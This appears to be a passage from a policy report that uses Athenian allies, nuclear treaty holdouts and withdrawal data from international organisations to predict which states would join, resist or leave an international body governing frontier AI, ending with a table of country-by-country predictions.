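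The Athenian politician Cleon wanted to execute all the men of Mytilene. In the speech that Thucydides gives him, he complains that the Mytileneans rebelled even though they had a fortified island, their own warships, their independence and Athens's highest consideration. If he was right about their treatment, generosity had not kept them loyal. Both speeches need some caution, because the Mytilenean envoys wanted Spartan help, Cleon wanted a massacre, and Thucydides admitted that he wrote speeches partly according to what he thought each occasion called for.

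Thasos and Mytilene fit the middle row of the table. Both had joined and kept their ships, and both thought Athens was about to take what they had left. Chios also had ships and could have reasoned as Mytilene did, but it stayed until 412, after Athens had lost a huge expedition in Sicily. The three factors help show which cities could revolt, while the timing depended on how weak Athens looked and whether Sparta would help.

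Thucydides placed some of the blame on the allies. Many had chosen to pay money instead of serving in the fleet, so Athens built up its navy at their expense. When they revolted, they were unprepared for war and had little experience of it. A member of a joint developer could make the same mistake by paying its dues, closing its laboratories and letting the developer hire its engineers.

Thucydides also wrote far more about cities that revolted than about cities that stayed. The league eventually had well over a hundred members, and we don't know how many were as rich or frightened as Thasos but kept paying. These cases make the test plausible, but they can't show how often its predictions would be right.

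### Nuclear holdouts and North Korea

India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. All three had dangerous enemies, and joining would have meant giving up a weapon each had or wanted. India lost a war to China in 1962, and China tested its first nuclear bomb two years later. Israel had probably assembled its first crude weapons by 1967, a year before the treaty opened for signature. Pakistan began its weapons programme in 1972, weeks after losing its eastern half in a war with India.

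A state can stay out of a treaty without opposing it. South Sudan, which became independent in 2011, had still not joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2025, though nobody suspects it of seeking nuclear weapons.

India's main objection to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was that it allowed the five countries that had tested nuclear weapons before 1967 to keep them but barred all others from having them. This exemption made the treaty acceptable to the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, which joined at the start, although China and France waited until 1992. Probably none of the five would have joined a treaty that required them all to disarm at once.

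The founders of an AI body would similarly have to choose whether to exempt the United States and China from its limits. Without an exemption, either country might refuse to join. If both were exempt, the next most capable states would have the strongest reason to refuse, because they would give up their chance to catch up. The prediction that the most capable states stay out therefore applies only to a body that would take away their lead.

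South Africa shows that a state with an excellent outside option can still decide to join. It built six nuclear weapons outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, dismantled them and joined in 1991. By then it faced less of a threat, because the last Cuban troops had left Angola and the Soviet Union was collapsing. It had more to gain from joining, because the government wanted to end its international isolation. Its white leaders may also not have wanted a black government to inherit the bombs, a motive the test doesn't cover.

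Ukraine joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1994 and gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory in return for security assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain. Russia had kept operational control of the weapons, so keeping them would have been less useful to Ukraine than it seemed. Despite its assurances, Russia invaded in 2014 and again in 2022, and any government thinking of handing frontier AI to an international body will remember that.

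North Korea was the first member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty to announce its withdrawal. It joined in 1985, reportedly because the Soviet Union required this before it would supply nuclear reactors, which never arrived. In 1993, after the IAEA demanded access to two suspicious sites, North Korea gave notice that it would leave, but suspended the notice a day before it took effect. The following year it agreed to freeze its plutonium production, and the United States promised it fuel oil and two reactors.

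The deal broke down in 2002. In January President George W. Bush called North Korea, Iran and Iraq an "axis of evil". In October American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, and the oil deliveries soon stopped. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December, announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

All three factors had shifted as the test requires. The benefits had stopped, the United States was preparing to invade Iraq, and North Korea had about 8,000 spent fuel rods from which it could extract plutonium. It could also rely on China for trade. But North Korea's cheating came before the benefits stopped and probably helped end them, which complicates this reading. It may have wanted a bomb all along and used the treaty to gain time.

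Iran, by comparison, had lived with sanctions and threats of attack for many years but was still a member when Israel and the United States bombed it in June 2025. It didn't yet have a nuclear weapon or a neighbour as committed to its survival as China was to North Korea's, so it would have been more exposed after leaving.

Mytilene left because it expected to become weaker, whereas North Korea left after its secret work had made it stronger. A member of an AI body could leave in either situation. If its engineers were gradually moving to a joint developer, it would have only a few years to leave, but if it had a secret laboratory, it could wait until it was ready.

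### How often do states leave?

Most organisations lose members in less dramatic ways than in the cases of Greek cities and nuclear weapons. In *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, the political scientists von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026) summarise a dataset they compiled mainly from news reports. It covers 534 organisations and 198 countries and includes 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year. They find no recent increase. About half of the withdrawals came after 1945, judging by the roughly 200 they counted in earlier work on that period.

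States also rarely withdraw from treaties. Between 1945 and 2010, they ratified multilateral treaties more than 74,000 times and withdrew from them fewer than 600 times.

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas think governments usually leave to bargain. A dissatisfied member first tries votes, money and diplomacy. If these fail, it threatens to leave, but about 90% of such threats are never carried out. In 2018, for example, Donald Trump threatened to take the United States out of the Universal Postal Union, then dropped the threat after winning lower costs for American mail. About half of the states that do leave come back later.

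Two things make a withdrawal more likely:

- The state wants policies that differ a lot from what other members want. It is then both unhappy with the organisation and unlikely to win a vote.
- The state is losing power relative to others. It expects to have less influence later, so it uses the threat now. A rising state can wait.

The second finding matches what the Mytileneans told the Spartans, and it bears on when states would resist an AI body. If China expected to overtake the United States in a few years, it could safely stay in and renegotiate later. A member that was falling behind would be more tempted to leave.

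Nationalist or populist governments are not consistently more likely to withdraw, and states don't leave organisations with tough enforcement more often than they leave others. The enforcement finding is only limited encouragement for an AI body, because the dataset covers only departures, and states that strongly objected to tough enforcement may never have joined.

*Exit from intergovernmental organizations* examines how domestic politics affects whether disagreement leads a state to leave. Domestic politics would help explain why Britain left the European Union while other unhappy members stayed. It also means an election could lead a state to leave an AI body even if the body itself had not changed.

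One state's departure from an international body seldom leads others to leave, but a powerful state's departure is more likely to. After Britain left the UN Industrial Development Organization in 2012, eight other states had left by 2017. They may have been copying Britain, or they may have shared its complaints. The same uncertainty applies to the European governments that joined the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank one after another.

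The closest parallel in the dataset may be the International Whaling Commission, because it tells its members to stop doing something profitable. Canada left after the commission agreed to a moratorium on commercial whaling in 1982. Iceland left in 1992 and returned ten years later. Japan tried many times to change the rules and failed, then announced in 2018 that it would leave. Leaving let Japan hunt whales in its own waters, which was what it wanted. Most members had no whaling industry and no reason to leave.

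Most organisations survive losing members. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024), in *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, doubt that withdrawals generally kill an organisation, although they warn in a later summary that the departure of founding members increases the risk. An AI body would be less robust than most. The whaling commission can continue even if some countries catch whales, but a single departing member with enough chips to train frontier AI could defeat an AI body's purpose, even if everyone else stayed.

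### What governments said in 2026

On 23 September 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, told a UN Security Council meeting about AI that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control of superintelligence" (Yeni Şafak, *US 'totally rejects' globalist controls on superintelligence at UN*). He saw no reason to pause development and urged each country to regulate AI for its own people. President Trump had rejected any international scheme the day before (Aguirre, 2026, *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*).

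The other permanent members that spoke were more supportive of international rules. Hürriyet Daily News (2026) reported that China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulation, emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation. The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, wanted an international framework. His British counterpart, Ed Miliband, said protecting the public could not be left to technology companies, which supports regulation but doesn't commit Britain to a global body.

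Two days earlier, Finland and Norway had published a declaration that came closer to proposing one. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) asks UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. Norway's prime minister compared the institution to the IAEA (Anews, *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development*, 2026). In this report's terms, it would be an inspectorate, perhaps a weak one.

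The first 22 signatories came from 20 countries and the European Commission. They included the leaders of Germany, Canada, the Netherlands, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the United States, China, Britain and France were missing. The call is not binding. None of the 20 countries has nuclear weapons of its own, and none is home to a leading developer of frontier AI. This fits the test's prediction, since these governments would have the least to give up.

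The United States and China have meanwhile started to talk directly about AI. At their first meeting, in Switzerland in 2024, Chinese officials treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and complained about export controls instead, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), which draws on interviews with four people who were there. Jake Sullivan, the American national security adviser at the time, said Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal for limits as a trap. The two governments still agreed later that year to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

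In May 2026 Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed (TAG24, *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*). In September they added a channel for warning each other about serious incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). In November US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026).

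Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), from the Chinese state outlet Global Times, described Xi's remarks more generally, as a call to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control. Neither account mentions inspection or limits on development.

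The dispute over chips got worse in the same week. On 16 November the United States announced that it would require licences to ship advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, except for companies headquartered in the United States. The aim was to stop Chinese firms from using American chips in other countries' data centres, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. China threatened countermeasures. Since October, the two governments have added a promise about military AI but are no closer to accepting a body with authority over both.

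### What would they accept if it bound them?

China's support for global governance is weak evidence that it would join, because China risks little by offering support while the United States is certain to refuse. Beijing wants the UN to play a central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, and a body under the Security Council would give China a veto, which is what the Soviet Union wanted in 1946. The way Chinese officials responded when the Americans raised actual risks in Switzerland in 2024 is better evidence than their speeches in New York, but that was before anyone had seen some of the systems that now worry them.

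The American refusal is also less complete than it sounds. Kratsios rejected control by a global body, but not American control over other countries' AI. The chip rule of 16 November already lets Washington decide who in Singapore or Brazil can build a large data centre with American chips. A government that does this alone might be willing to lead an enforcing coalition, as long as the arrangement was not called global governance.

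American policy can also change quickly. In May 2026 Aalok Mehta, who directs an AI centre in Washington, told the Los Angeles Times that almost no American policymakers supported formal talks with China about governing AI. Within days the American and Chinese presidents had agreed to start such talks, partly because Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed both governments. A more alarming model might move them further, though agreeing to talk is a far smaller step than admitting inspectors.

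Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the September summit may have come close to the most that the United States and China can agree on for now, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. He argues that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Under the test, both countries value their outside options too highly to give them up.

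The states that signed the Finnish and Norwegian declaration want an institution, but they have promised only to explore one. Kazakhstan was able to sign the declaration and also become a founding member of WAICO, China's AI organisation, because neither requires much.

### States in the middle

*Brokerage in the Black Box* studies three swing states between the American and Chinese camps. Its evidence is descriptive, and it does not claim that their governments follow a deliberate plan, but it gives a good idea of their outside options.

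South Korea would delay its decision, because having to choose sides quickly would hurt it more than almost any other country. It makes more than 60% of the world's memory chips, and in 2024 more than half of its semiconductor exports went to China, but it depends on the United States for its defence. After the United States restricted chip exports to China in 2022, South Korea obtained waivers that let Samsung and SK Hynix keep supplying American equipment to their Chinese factories. It has also announced a fund of 100 trillion won, partly to support South Korean AI models.

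Singapore cooperates with each side on different subjects. Its data centres, undersea cables and reputation for reliable rules would make it a useful host for an inspectorate. It has no frontier AI to lose and has already signed the Finnish and Norwegian declaration. But the American chip rule two months later suggests that Singapore might resent a body that could cut off its supplies because of what its customers did.

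India tries to change what the negotiations are about, as it did at the 2023 G20 summit, where it moved the discussion towards development and access. It works with the United States on chips and defence technology while speaking for poorer countries that distrust Washington. It would do better outside a global body than the other two countries would because it has nuclear weapons, a huge domestic market and many software engineers, although it still lacks a leading frontier model. It has also spent more than half a century outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it considers unfair.

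### Applying the test

The table below assumes an inspectorate that sets binding limits on frontier AI, has access to data centres, and applies the same rules to every member. The entries are inferences from the three-factor test, and no government has announced any of them as its policy towards such a body.

| States | Likeliest behaviour (inference) | Reason | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
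| United States | Stays out, but makes narrow deals with China | It has the best outside option and little to gain from others' technology | A disaster, China drawing level, or a veto |
| China | Supports a UN body in public and resists inspection | It hopes to catch up and suspects a trap | Equal limits on the United States and an end to chip controls |
| Russia | Stays out, or joins to obstruct | It is weak in AI, but its nuclear weapons let it refuse demands | Pressure from China or relief from sanctions |
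| Britain and France | Join if the United States does, and otherwise support weaker rules | They trust most of the likely members and can't match the leaders alone | Inspectors near their nuclear forces, or a sudden lead in AI |
| India, Pakistan and Israel | Hold out for better terms | They have close enemies and a record of refusing | A founder's seat for India, Indian membership for Pakistan, American guarantees for Israel |
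| North Korea | Stays out, or joins and cheats | It feels threatened and has survived leaving a treaty before | Strong pressure from China |
| Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea | Bargain hard, then follow the United States | The body needs their chips or chipmaking equipment, but they need American protection | A rift with Washington, or competing suppliers |
| Singapore and similar swing states | Join early and offer to host or inspect | They gain influence and give up little | Rules that force them to break with one side |
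| Small states | Join and rarely leave | They have almost no outside option | Broken promises and a rival sponsor |

The predictions for small states and North Korea are probably the safest, because their positions depend least on the treaty's details. The prediction for China is the least certain, because its leaders may fear losing control of AI more than their negotiators admitted in 2024, and an equal limit would stop the American lead from growing.

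The test doesn't capture Taiwan's difficulty in joining. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI processors, but it isn't a UN member, and China would probably try to keep it out of any UN body. The IAEA has long inspected Taiwan's nuclear plants even though Taiwan isn't a member of the agency. An AI inspectorate could do the same, but Taiwan would then take on the burdens of membership without getting a vote.

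Which states refuse first would depend on the body's design. If the United States and China exempted themselves from the limits, both would probably join, and India would have the best reason to refuse. If they formed a coalition to enforce the limits on every state, staying out would no longer be a way to escape them, so most states would join or keep quiet. Russia could still refuse, because bombing its data centres would risk nuclear war. A body that developed AI jointly would offer larger benefits, so small states would be keener to join, but the chip suppliers could demand the most before it built its first data centre.

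Among the states that did join, India would be the most likely to leave. Like Mytilene when it revolted against Athens, India would have its own forces and could claim that the leading members had respected its independence only because they were leaving it until last. South Korea might have as many grievances, but leaving would be much riskier for it, with American troops on its territory and North Korea across the border. A small state that fell out with the body over a single data centre, as Thasos did with Athens over a mine, would probably cheat or complain rather than leave, because it couldn't win a contest of strength.

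The first sign of trouble would most likely be a threat to leave. Nine in ten such threats in von Borzyskowski and Vabulas's data did not lead to withdrawal, and if that rate held here, the body could usually negotiate. But a member with enough chips could train a frontier model within an ordinary notice period of six months to a year, so the other members might not wait to find out whether the threat was serious.
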